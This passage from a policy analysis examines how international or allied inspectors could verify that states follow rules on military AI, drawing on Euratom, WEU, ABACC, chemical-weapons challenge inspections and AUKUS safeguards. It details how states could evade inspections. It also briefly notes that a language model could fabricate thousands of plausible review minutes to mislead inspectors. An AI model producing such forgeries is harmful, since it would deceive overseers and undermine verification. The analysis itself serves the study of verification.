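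They might sign for several reasons. The allies may share the fault. A published finding about an American model's mistakes could help an enemy defeat British forces using the same model. A finding that a strike lacked proper approval could embarrass the ally that supplied the intelligence or the air base. Personal loyalty may also matter. CIPS's *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026) disputes the claim that strict oversight governs the alliance, and describes how intelligence professionals who work side by side develop a solidarity that does not always follow their political leaders' priorities. It describes intelligence staff, not their overseers, but an allied review team would probably recruit some of its technical experts from the same circles.

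An ally may also depend on the state it is inspecting. In early 2025, after a public argument between President Zelensky and President Trump at the White House, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it (ISDP, 2025). This shows how abruptly a supplier can cut off a partner that is at war, although it does not show that Washington would punish a critical reviewer, since Ukraine had not inspected anything American. A small country would have to weigh the risk of being cut off before publishing a bad rating of American oversight, while the United States would risk much less by criticizing the small country.

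The allies' suppliers overlap too. The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) describes investments in defense-related technology across NATO countries, and under its revised AI strategy, NATO relies on the fund to help bring in AI from private firms. A government that had financed a company or bought its model would partly be judging its own decision when it reviewed another country's use of that model. None of the three AUKUS countries would be an outsider when reviewing algorithms they had developed together, and all three might overlook the same fault.

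Defenders of allied review can reply that allies criticize each other all the time, and FATF offers the best evidence. By May 2026, FATF (2026) had published ratings for seven countries in its new round. On the first six of the 11 measures of effectiveness, Belgium got five "moderate" ratings and Austria got four. "Moderate" is the second-lowest of four grades and means a country needs major improvements. Across all seven countries, 18 of the 42 ratings on these measures were "moderate" and none was "low". Governments evidently will sign public criticism of friendly governments. There may have been no "low" ratings because the first countries were fairly good, or because their peers were reluctant to give one.

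But FATF's members include China as well as the United States and most of its allies. Delegates from more than 200 jurisdictions and observer bodies attended the February 2026 meeting that adopted the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026). A review confined to NATO or AUKUS would include no rival who could object that a draft was too lenient. Disclosing weaknesses in Belgium's money-laundering controls also gave no enemy a military advantage, whereas disclosing weaknesses in the oversight of military AI might.

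Political quarrels between allies are weaker evidence, because governments can argue about policy without inspecting each other's records. The dispute over Ukraine in 2025 was about aid and the war. In a House of Lords debate late that year on sharing intelligence with the United States, the minister, Lord Hanson, stressed that Britain gathers its own intelligence and praised the Five Eyes partnership (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *United States*, 2025). In neither case had an ally inspected classified American records and then published a violation. The SWIFT overseers did block some American searches, but the United States needed Europe's cooperation to get the data.

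A clean allied report should therefore do little to persuade an adversary, unless the allies had already published some bad ratings. A bad rating would be much more convincing, because the reviewers would have had many reasons to suppress it. If Norway publicly rated American oversight "moderate", officials in Beijing could reasonably believe it was no better.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a deal led by the United States and China that would restrict the training of advanced AI. Because the two governments distrust each other, the plan helps each verify compliance to its own satisfaction. Intelligence agencies from the participating countries would help find AI chips. Under this plan, an American ally would be useful mainly for telling Washington what it had found, not for reassuring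 China, which would still want to check for itself.

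## Has an adversary ever accepted inspection by allies?

The closest case comes from the 1960s, when the Soviet Union had to decide whether to trust Western European inspectors to confirm that West Germany was not making nuclear weapons. It refused to rely on them alone, but accepted them once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the right to check their work. Two other regional inspectorates help to show how much that outside check mattered. West Germany's allies ran one without any outside check. Brazil and Argentina, former rivals, run the other, and the IAEA checks both countries.

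### Why Moscow would not rely on Euratom

Euratom, the nuclear organization of the six Common Market countries, already had its own inspectors when the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons would promise in the treaty not to make any, and someone had to verify that they kept the promise. Bunn (2006), who negotiated for the United States, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that West Germany and Italy did not want the IAEA to do this because some of its inspectors might be Soviet nationals. An IAEA text describes a wider fear that international inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It also records that Euratom's non-nuclear members demanded that their own inspections count as equal to the IAEA's.

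The Soviet Union objected that allies would be inspecting allies. In January 1967 Bunn, who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), wrote a memorandum about a lunch with Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat. According to ACDA's *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Other Arms Control Matters* (1967), the Soviet position was that Moscow "could not accept control of NATO members by other NATO members", and Vorontsov expected no change. Some Americans had shared the worry. In 1958 the financier Bernard Baruch wrote to President Eisenhower for reassurance that Euratom would not be allowed to inspect itself.

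Euratom was more independent of its members than the word "self-inspection" suggests. In August 1967 the chief American negotiator, William Foster, pointed out to the Soviets that Euratom legally owned all the material in its members' civilian programs that could fuel a bomb. Four facilities were off limits even to their host governments unless Euratom agreed. These details come from an official history released by the U.S. Department of State. Euratom could therefore resist a single member government in a way that a visiting team of allied officers could not. That did not satisfy Moscow, which was worried about Euratom's members as a group.

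The first American draft, in August 1965, called for IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", which would have let Euratom's inspections qualify. The Soviets insisted on naming only the IAEA, and still did in April 1967, according to the Wilson Center (1967). Yet they refused inspection even of their own civilian nuclear plants. The two sides disagreed so strongly that one American draft left out the inspection article.

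An American official suggested that Euratom's inspectors could act like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA like an outside accountant who periodically checked the books. This did not persuade West Germany and Italy, but a Soviet negotiator, Roland Timerbaev, arrived at a similar idea. He proposed letting countries accept IAEA inspection "either individually or together with other states", so that Euratom's members could negotiate as a group. Bunn recalls that the American and Soviet delegations drafted a text together, although neither had permission to change its position. Each delegation reported the text to its own capital as the other side's draft.

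On September 1, 1967, the chief Soviet delegate, Roshchin, offered a text that included Timerbaev's phrase. He called it the best possible compromise, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. The Soviets would not let the treaty mention any inspection system other than the IAEA's, but they understood that Euratom would negotiate for its members. Foster told Washington that the IAEA would verify Euratom's system, not replace it. West Germany complained that the text did not clearly provide for this, and Italy complained that it did not treat the two inspectorates as equals.

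With small changes, the text became Article III of the treaty. The article does not name Euratom. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons then delayed ratifying the treaty until they had negotiated inspection rules they could accept, and the delay gave them a strong bargaining position with the IAEA.

### What the IAEA checks for itself

Those negotiations led to an agreement signed in April 1973, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193. The table shows how *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (IAEA, 1973) divides the work.

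| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Collects reports from plant operators, keeps central accounts and reports changes every month | Tests Euratom's findings, partly with its own measurements |
| Plant designs | Collects the information and may keep the most sensitive designs on its own premises | Examines the designs jointly with Euratom |
| Routine inspections | Plans them and carries them out | Attends some of them, usually to watch Euratom's inspectors |
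| Samples of material | Takes them from randomly selected batches | Normally gets samples from the same batches, taken at the same time |
| Inspection records | Hands over working papers if the IAEA attended, and otherwise a report | Reviews them |

Without its own measurements, the IAEA could only have passed on what Euratom had told it. The agreement requires the IAEA to make some measurements itself, and lets its inspectors do more than observe when they find that the need is essential, urgent and could not have been foreseen. But they do most of their work alongside Euratom, and the two agencies agree in advance on the maximum inspection effort each plant will normally receive. If an operator fooled both teams with the same trick, the second team would add little.

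Euratom can object to individual IAEA inspectors, which partly addressed German and Italian worries about Soviet nationals. If repeated objections impede inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board can also act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. It doesn't need proof of cheating, so a state gains little by preventing inspectors from finding evidence.

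The IAEA is not allowed to share what it learns with other governments, but it may give its Board the details needed for the Board's work. The Soviet Union had a seat on the Board, so it could question the inspectorate's conclusions without sending anyone into a German reactor. An allied review of military AI that reported only to NATO governments would not give China that opportunity.

The agreement took effect only in 1977. According to the European Commission (1979), even the detailed rules for sharing the work had come out of "lengthy and difficult discussions".

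For years afterward the two organizations often duplicated each other's work. In April 1992 they agreed on the New Partnership Approach, which introduced a principle of "one job, one person". If a task needed only one inspector, someone from either organization could do it and both would use the result. They also began to share instruments and laboratory analysis, and to replace some inspectors' visits with equipment. Each still had to reach its own conclusion about whether material was missing.

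The partnership saved money, but one shared measurement is weaker evidence than two separate ones. The agreement also came four months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Moscow had accepted a European inspectorate whose work was checked by an outside body, but we can't assume it would have accepted this closer partnership during the Cold War.

### How West Germany's allies inspected its weapons

While Euratom inspected civilian plants, the Western European Union (WEU), a defense pact of Britain and the six Common Market countries, inspected armies. Its Agency for the Control of Armaments existed mainly to reassure West Germany's neighbors about German rearmament.

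In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He also promised that it would not make long-range missiles, large warships or strategic bombers, though members of the Western European Union (WEU) could relax those limits by a two-thirds vote. All seven WEU members accepted controls on their stocks of major weapons on the European mainland.

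The agency's powers look impressive in the treaty texts published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1955). Inspectors were to have "free access on demand" to factories, depots and the relevant accounts, and to make spot checks at irregular intervals. The director served a single five-year term, so he did not have to worry about reappointment.

The same texts contain large exceptions. The agency could not inspect anything in Britain. NATO authorities inspected the forces and depots under NATO command, which included most of the forces Britain kept on the mainland. For forces under national control, the agency had to accept each government's figure for how many weapons it needed. Its staff had to keep what they learned secret under NATO's security rules, and the agency reported to the WEU's governing council.

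Inspectors' access to private factories was also restricted. In December 1957 the seven governments signed a convention to protect firms from abuses by inspectors, such as leaks of trade secrets. Until all seven had ratified it, inspectors could enter a factory only if the government and the firm agreed, which meant giving notice. Vice-Admiral Hughes Hallett, who reported on the agency to the WEU's parliamentary assembly, complained to the British Parliament that this conflicted with the treaty's provision for irregular checks (Hansard, 1959). Three years later only Britain, West Germany and Belgium had ratified the convention (Hansard, 1962).

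In *Arms control*, the historian Jenny Raflik describes an agency of about 20 experts, who inspected in groups of three and gave governments advance notice. She attributes the main obstruction to France and Britain, not West Germany. Britain kept the agency out of its depots on the mainland by arguing that they belonged to NATO. France refused to put its nuclear weapons under WEU supervision. In 1970 France also failed to declare fighter aircraft that it had built for Israel but could not deliver because of an embargo.

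The agency inspected 22 depots and 11 arms factories in 1958, and a British minister told Parliament that it had found no breach of the treaty (Hansard, 1959). The agency carried out 20 inspections in West Germany in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962. The government told Parliament that the agency was satisfied with its visits (Hansard, 1963).

West Germany could have kept all its promises and still helped to build nuclear weapons. William Warbey, a Labour member of Parliament, pointed out in the 1959 debate that Adenauer had promised only not to make them on German territory. Nothing prevented West Germany from making them with France on French soil. Warbey correctly suspected that such plans existed. Raflik describes a secret agreement of January 1957 on joint military research that extended to atomic work, and another that November between France, West Germany and Italy. The WEU learned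 of them only afterward. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power in 1958, so no joint bomb resulted.

The minister replied to Warbey that the agency would notice such weapons because it monitored stocks. But France would not let it monitor nuclear stocks, and the agency employed no nuclear weapons experts, as the government admitted in Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control*. A report of no violations could have been accurate and still left out what Moscow wanted to know. An allied review of military AI could fail in the same way if the inspected state had promised only that its own forces would follow a rule, because that state could move the forbidden work to a partner's computers.

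No Soviet assessment of the agency's findings appears to be public, but the available evidence suggests that Moscow gave them little weight. In May 1955, the month West Germany joined NATO, the Soviet Union and its allies founded the Warsaw Pact and cited German rearmament as a reason. In January 1967, after the WEU's inspectors had been at work for about a decade, Vorontsov was still pressing Bunn about reports that West Germany wanted a share in a European nuclear force. All the WEU's members belonged to NATO, so the Soviet objection to NATO countries inspecting one another applied to this agency too. This evidence is indirect, because the Soviet Union may have distrusted the agency for being weak on nuclear weapons rather than for being run by allies.

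The agency did help persuade its founders. Raflik concludes that it restored trust between France and West Germany, which had fought each other only a decade before the agency began. French officials helped run the inspections, so France did not have to take another country's word for the results. Hughes Hallett thought the members knew more about one another's forces than independent states ever had.

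### Two rivals with a shared inspectorate

Brazil and Argentina have the best-known system in which each side inspects the other. Both had military governments in the 1970s, and both worked on enriching uranium in plants closed to foreign inspectors. Argentina revealed its enrichment plant in 1983, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it had mastered the technology. By then both countries had elected civilian presidents, who began to visit each other's nuclear sites.

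In July 1991 the governments of Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear organizations, and each country's inspectors inspect the other's plants.

An Argentine inspector in Brazil was in a different position from a British inspector in Germany, because Argentina would have been in the most danger if Brazil had been secretly making a bomb. The inspector therefore had every reason to look hard, which is the bias that makes a messenger believable in Kydd's first model. Argentina also needed no one else to vouch for the inspector.

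Mutual inspection is less convincing to a third country. Brazil and Argentina might both have wanted to keep their enrichment technology from foreigners, and each could have overlooked the other's minor violations in return for the same favor. Foreign suppliers of nuclear equipment wanted IAEA inspection as well. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that follows the Euratom model. Under it, the IAEA verifies the joint system's findings, makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions.

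That combination has satisfied some demanding outsiders. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments control nuclear exports, tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology. The Group normally expects a buyer to have accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's more intrusive inspection rules. But it let buyers substitute, in the interim, a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's Board, which suited Brazil and Argentina.

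Argentina and Brazil were hardly enemies by the time ABACC started. They had been improving relations for years, neither had a nuclear weapon, and the inspections confirmed a decision both had largely made not to build one. The United States and China have made no comparable decision about military AI.

### How much an outside check adds

In these three cases, outsiders accepted regional findings when an independent body could repeat part of the work. Euratom is the best test, because its inspectors were much the same with and without the IAEA, and Moscow accepted them only when the IAEA was involved. But Moscow had other reasons to compromise. Vorontsov told Bunn that a West German signature on the treaty would be a concrete sign of better relations, and the Soviets could not get one if they insisted on inspection by the IAEA alone.

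The WEU agency fits the pattern, since it had no outside check and no adversary is known to have relied on it, but it had too many other weaknesses to be strong evidence. ABACC fits too, but it had been working for only about two years when the IAEA's agreement took effect in 1994, so there is little to compare.

The earlier example also gives a reason to expect this pattern. Allied reviewers missed 20 of every 100 cheating states and hid what they found about another 40, so a clean report raised an adversary's belief in compliance only to about 61%. If an outside body repeated enough of the work to expose half of the false clean reports, and never wrongly accused a complying state, only 30 of every 100 cheating states would keep a clean report, and belief would rise to about 76%. The allies might also hide less if they expected to be caught, which would raise belief further.

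The outside body doesn't have to inspect everything. The IAEA, for example, attended only some of Euratom's inspections. But the outside body must be free to choose which checks to repeat, and it needs evidence that the first inspectors had no chance to alter.

### Why approvals are harder to check than uranium

Uranium and plutonium suit this kind of repeated checking because changing the records doesn't change the amount of material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60. Its books should show 190. If inspectors measure 187, then 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", which the IAEA agreement defines as the difference between the books and the physical count. The difference may only be measurement error, but the plant has to explain it. The IAEA can find the difference with its own instruments, without relying on Euratom's reports.

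Nothing similar constrains the records of a review board. An official can write a missing approval and backdate it, and a second attester would read the same forgery. Software is no easier to verify, because a military can copy a targeting model to another network and leave the original in place. An attester who found the declared copy where it should be would not learn whether other copies exist. A rule of use has no physical quantity to measure, and its text is the same whether or not officers follow it.

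The WEU's inspectors avoided this difficulty because their treaty limited inspections to finished weapons and components, "and not to processes". They could count howitzers above a given caliber but never had to judge how an army decided to fire them. So we can learn little about inspecting military decisions even from the one case in which allies inspected each other's armed forces.

Euratom's case has a different gap, because its agreement with the IAEA covers only peaceful activities. A country may withdraw material for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a naval reactor, without having to give the IAEA any classified information about that use. Moscow accepted an outside check on civilian plants, where the secrets were mainly commercial, but every file in a review of classified targeting AI would be military.

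Allies are useful reviewers of military AI because they can see files that other outsiders cannot, but an outside body would need to see some of those files to repeat the allies' work. NATO's review board has no power to inspect members, so it would give an outside body nothing to check.

The practice of observing the first inspectors might transfer to military AI better than the measurements would. An outside observer could sit with an allied team without opening a classified file, and see whether the team chose the sample itself, whether it interviewed officers without a minder present, and whether the rating it signed matched the one its governments published. This would help expose allies who hid a bad result, but it would not expose a forgery that had fooled them.

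In the example above, an observer who exposed half of the hidden results would still leave 40 cheating states with clean reports. A clean report would raise belief to about 70%, which is better than 61% but lower than the 76% from a body that could repeat the work. Reviewers who wanted to cheat could also agree on the rating in private, before the observer saw anyone sign.

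## What could international inspectors learn under managed access?

International inspectors would have to enter rooms that contain military secrets to repeat some of the allied reviewers' work. Managed access is meant to make this tolerable by letting the host cover or remove sensitive items, as long as it still helps the inspectors answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that almost every country has joined, has the most detailed rules for managed access.

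### How a challenge inspection works

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection, even at a military base, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, sends a team that includes no citizens of either state. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the full procedure.

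The host learns which site the team wants to see at least 12 hours before the team enters the country. If the host objects to the accuser's proposed boundary, it can propose another that encloses the whole of the first. The two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's boundary stands. Meanwhile, the inspectors photograph and log vehicles leaving the site. They may inspect those vehicles, except private cars, but may not search people. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so up to five days can pass between the host learning the location and the inspectors getting inside.

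Once inside, the team negotiates access to each place. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- take sensitive papers out of offices
- put covers over equipment, displays and stores
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their residues are present
- let the team enter only a certain number or percentage of the buildings
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

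Inspectors may enter only a limited number of buildings, but they choose which ones, so a host hiding a violation in one of 20 buildings cannot steer them away from it. The treaty's term for this is random selective access, and the treaty allows the same method inside a sensitive building.

When the host withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may withhold things to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. In practice, the host decides how much to show, and the inspectors have to leave after 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension.

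The inspectors' report must describe how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do the job. The host sees a draft and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of circulation, but the OPCW's staff make the final decision. This makes the inspectors harder to silence than any American auditor or SWIFT reviewer. The accusing country may send an observer, who can stay in touch with their embassy throughout but can enter the site only as far as the host permits.

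### A procedure nobody has used

No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, although several, including the United States, have accused others of breaking the treaty. Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base. Requesting an inspection is a serious public accusation, and if inspectors found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might have revealed what its spies believed. Whatever the reason for the lack of requests, an adversary has no record from which to judge how often these inspections would catch a cheat.

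Britain ran practice inspections at some of its own military sites in the late 1980s, during negotiations over the chemical weapons treaty. It concluded that a host could usually satisfy the inspectors while protecting unrelated secrets, and the exercises helped shape the rules on managed access. They are good evidence that the procedure is workable, but much weaker evidence about whether inspectors would catch a violation, because nobody at those sites was trying to hide a chemical weapon.

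The procedure also relies on chemical weapons being hard to hide. Nerve agents come in bulky containers and leave residues, so inspectors may still find evidence after a five-day wait. In that time a host could easily delete a targeting model, and an officer could carry a copy out on a drive in a pocket, since inspectors may not search people. If the host had logged off the computers, the team could not look for what was left on them. Inspectors of military AI would need to get inside much sooner. The treaty already provides for faster access at facilities a state has declared, where the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours of entering the country. At most of these facilities, the briefing that follows may last no more than three hours.

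Nuclear inspectors get access faster still. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, they normally give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Its Article 7, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lets the host request managed access to stop weapons know-how from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. These restrictions must still let inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

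That is a stronger obligation than the chemical treaty's "every reasonable effort", because a host that tries hard but fails to satisfy the inspectors has not met it. But countries without nuclear weapons accepted these rules mainly for civilian activities. Each nuclear-armed state chooses which of the protocol's measures to accept, and the United States and China would probably want the same freedom in an agreement on military AI.

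### Checking submarine fuel without seeing the reactor

Australia is negotiating how inspectors can account for nuclear material inside submarines whose reactors Britain and the United States want to keep secret. Under AUKUS, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight of these nuclear-powered ones. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the submarine programs of Australia, Brazil and South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the safeguards system. Some of the fuel would be weapons-grade uranium, enriched to between 93% and 97.3%.

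The standard safeguards agreement, which *NPT Briefing Book 2026* also reprints, lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for use in naval reactors, as Euratom's agreement does. The country must promise not to make weapons with the material, agree with the IAEA on when inspections will stop and resume, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. But the IAEA's consent must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so the inspectors have no right to see the reactor's design or to judge whether Australia should have the submarines.

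In June 2026, the three AUKUS governments promised the IAEA's board that the agency would still be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared nuclear material, has not misused declared facilities, and has no undeclared material or activities (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026).

The fuel will arrive in complete, welded power units. According to an earlier statement from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, nobody could use the fuel in a weapon without first processing it chemically, which would require plants Australia does not have and says it will not seek. Without looking inside the reactor, inspectors could presumably count the units, check that nobody had cut one open, and search the rest of the country for signs of a processing plant. They have already collected environmental samples at relevant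 locations.

Counts and seals would prove much less about a targeting model, because the military could copy it before inspectors arrived. Using the copy secretly would take only another computer, rather than anything like a processing plant.

China has objected to how the terms are being set. At the IAEA board meeting of November 18, 2026, its ambassador, Li Song, said the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, instead of leaving it to technical talks between the agency and Seoul. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports that he called AUKUS the first transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes and South Korea's the second. South Korea had formally asked for talks only that September, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA says S. Korea notifies intent to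 consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). China had already been making a similar case about Australia. A summary circulated by China's Permanent Mission to the IAEA (2025) describes a seminar it held in April 2025, with representatives of 33 member states, to promote discussion of AUKUS among governments.

The AUKUS governments reply that the IAEA has the authority to negotiate with each country directly and in confidence, and that China's proposal would amount to political interference. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), they say that any arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action", which does not settle whether the board could reject it. The drafting history gives China's position some support. According to VCDNP (2023), a research center in Vienna, the IAEA's director general originally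 proposed requiring the board's approval for such arrangements, but the final text requires only the agreement of "the Agency".

By September 2026, five years after the AUKUS announcement, Australia and the IAEA had not agreed on an arrangement, although both want one and the IAEA has decades of experience with nuclear material. No nuclear fuel may be transferred until they agree. A first agreement on what inspectors may see in a military AI office could easily take as long.

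China's complaint would probably come up again. If the inspected state and the inspectorate agreed in private on what the state could hide, an adversary reading the report would have to guess whether the hidden parts mattered. The two sides could publish those rules before the visit, because saying that the host may hide officers' names and test scores reveals almost nothing about the names or scores themselves.

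### An imagined visit to the review board

Suppose a state declares that it uses 40 AI systems in targeting and that its review board approved each system and every monthly update before use. After five years, the board has 2,400 files, and an international team arrives to check them under published rules.

Several weeks earlier, the state gave the inspectorate a numbered register listing every file and its approval date, without the names of the systems. The state can't drop an awkward file without leaving a gap in the numbering. In the board's office, the inspectors draw numbers at random, perhaps by rolling dice in front of their hosts, and the staff have an hour to produce each file. This keeps the hosts from knowing in advance which files the team will open, whereas the Treasury knew beforehand which 20 SWIFT searches European reviewers had chosen.

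The hosts then cover the names, the performance figures and anything that describes a sensor or a target. Black strips alone would hide too much. Inspectors couldn't tell, for example, whether the officer who built a system had also voted to approve it. So the hosts replace each name with a code that stays the same in every file, and each test score with a note of whether it met the board's own standard.

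Inspectors can still learn a lot from the review records. They can use the dates to check that the tests came before the vote and the vote before the system's first use. They can check that enough people signed and that the signers were authorized to. They count waivers separately, because a complete file may show only that the review was waived. They also look for dissent. If nobody objected in 2,400 reviews, either the systems were unusually good or the board did not examine them closely. A recorded objection followed by a new test and a second vote is better evidence that the board is working, although a state that expected inspectors could fabricate such records.

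Next, the inspectors choose a few covered lines and ask the hosts to show that each is what its label says. The hosts might uncover half of a line, or let one inspector read it without taking notes. The inspectors also pick a few signatories by code number, ask each of them separately what the board discussed, and compare the answers with the minutes. Well-rehearsed witnesses could pass this check, but it would be hard to rehearse them for whichever of the 2,400 files the inspectors might choose.

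The notes stay in a safe on the premises, much as the IAEA already examines especially sensitive plant designs on the host's property. The public report gives the number of files drawn, the faults found, the share of lines covered and the number of requests refused. It leaves out the dates, because a burst of approvals in one month might show that the military was preparing for an operation. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that an adversary's AI may draw such inferences from seemingly harmless compliance data, including data it stored years earlier.

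The team cannot tell whether the systems work, because the test scores are hidden. It has only the state's claim that they "met the standard", and the standard may be low. The team also cannot rule out that somebody fabricated the entire archive to mislead it. A language model could now draft thousands of sets of plausible minutes in a few days, so the interviews and any records kept outside the office matter more than they would have a few years ago.

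### How many files are enough?

If a fraction p of the files is faulty, a random draw of n files from a large archive includes at least one faulty file with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Files drawn | Chance of a faulty file if 1% are faulty | Chance if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% |
| 299 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Twenty files are therefore enough for inspectors to discover that a board is careless, but not that it occasionally breaks its own rules. These figures are nearly exact for an archive as large as 2,400 files.

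Time limits the team as well. If two inspectors need two hours for each file, five pairs working ten hours a day would read 75 files in three days, about as many as the chemical treaty's 84 hours would allow. They would need 12 days to read 299.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a faulty file when they see one. If the covers hide half of the faults, inspectors can detect only 2.5% of files as faulty when the true rate is 5%. Their chance of finding at least one faulty file in a sample of 59 then falls from 95% to about 78%, and they would need 119 files to get back to 95%. A host that wants to cover more could offer a larger sample in return, but that wouldn't help inspectors find a type of fault that the covers hide completely.

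Suppose a state that obeys all its rules still has clerical errors in 1% of its files. If inspectors refused a clean report over a single fault, that state would fail 45% of the time on a sample of 59 files. The inspectors would therefore have to let the host explain each fault, as a nuclear plant explains a few missing kilograms of material, but a cheating state would prepare its explanations in advance.

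No formula can determine how much risk is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation, and the two sides had other disagreements as well. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors. Governments could argue in the same way over 59 files or 299.

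### The systems that have no file

These calculations cover only the files on the register. A system the state never declared has no file, so the team cannot draw it, however many files it samples.

A clean report has a large effect on an adversary's belief that a state is complying. Suppose 100 states comply but have clerical errors in 1% of their files, and another 100 cheat by skipping proper reviews in 5% of cases. Inspectors draw 59 files from each state and issue a clean report only if they find no fault. About 55 of the complying states and five of the cheating states would pass, so a clean report would raise the adversary's belief in compliance from 50% to about 92%.

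Suppose half of the cheats keep their files in order and leave their worst systems off the register. Those 50 states pass as often as honest ones do. About 30 of the 100 cheats now get a clean report, so getting one raises belief in a state's honesty to only about 65%. If every cheat uses this method, belief stays at 50%, even if the inspectors double the sample or remove every cover. A state that knows inspectors are coming has good reason to cheat this way.

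To find omissions, the team needs a source other than the register. It could choose strikes at random and ask for the review file of each system involved, but the list of strikes might be incomplete too. It could also apply random selective access to the machines. If targeting officers use 200 workstations, the team picks 20, asks what software each one runs and compares the answers with the register. If an undeclared system runs on just two of the 200, this has a 19% chance of finding it. The host would want to log the machines off first, as the chemical treaty allows. It would then have to answer the inspectors' question another way, perhaps with a screen that shows only the names of the installed programs, though a host willing to falsify the register might falsify that screen as well.

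### Counting chips in data centers

Most proposals for inspecting AI start from the hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Governments could start this immediately with existing technology if they were willing to admit inspectors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more gradual approach, in which auditors would first receive anonymized reports of how the largest data centers use their chips and an international agency would later run trial inspections.

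Daley applies managed access to the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and could ask for managed access if the evidence pointed to an undeclared run. Daley would also let the inspected side check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is still "conjecture" whether monitors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else when a government is trying to deceive them.

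These proposals mostly concern the training of advanced models, and their inspectors would never read a review board's minutes. The inspectors could still help detect omissions by accounting for chips. But Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking a company's training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power for a war.

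A state could reduce that risk by separating civilian data centers from military ones. Inspectors would have wide access to the civilian sites and little or none to the military ones, roughly as nuclear safeguards cover a country's peaceful activities. The separation would be expensive for a military that buys its AI from commercial suppliers, as the Pentagon does. It would also be incomplete, since a company could train a model at an inspected site and send a copy to a military one.

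Inspectors could at least put an upper limit on the number of chips they had not seen. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 950,000 at civilian sites, no more than 50,000 could be doing military work elsewhere, provided the total was right and nobody had smuggled in more. That might be enough to rule out a secret effort to train a leading model, but 50,000 chips could still run a great many targeting systems.

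## Could a machine report compliance without revealing the secrets?

Managed access limits what inspectors see, but they remember what they do see. Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on another approach, called an information barrier, in which a machine examines the whole secret object and displays only an agreed answer, usually "pass" or "fail".

Information barriers were developed for inspecting warheads. A state that has promised to dismantle 500 warheads could hand over 500 fakes and keep the real ones. A good radiation detector could expose the fakes, but its readings would also reveal how the real ones work. An information barrier is a layer of electronics or software that hides those readings from the inspector, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains. According to *Quantifying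 Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), any method of verifying warheads must accept real ones, reject fakes and reveal nothing about the design. By 2018, fear of leaks had kept governments from putting such a method into practice for more than 50 years.

### Testing plutonium behind a barrier

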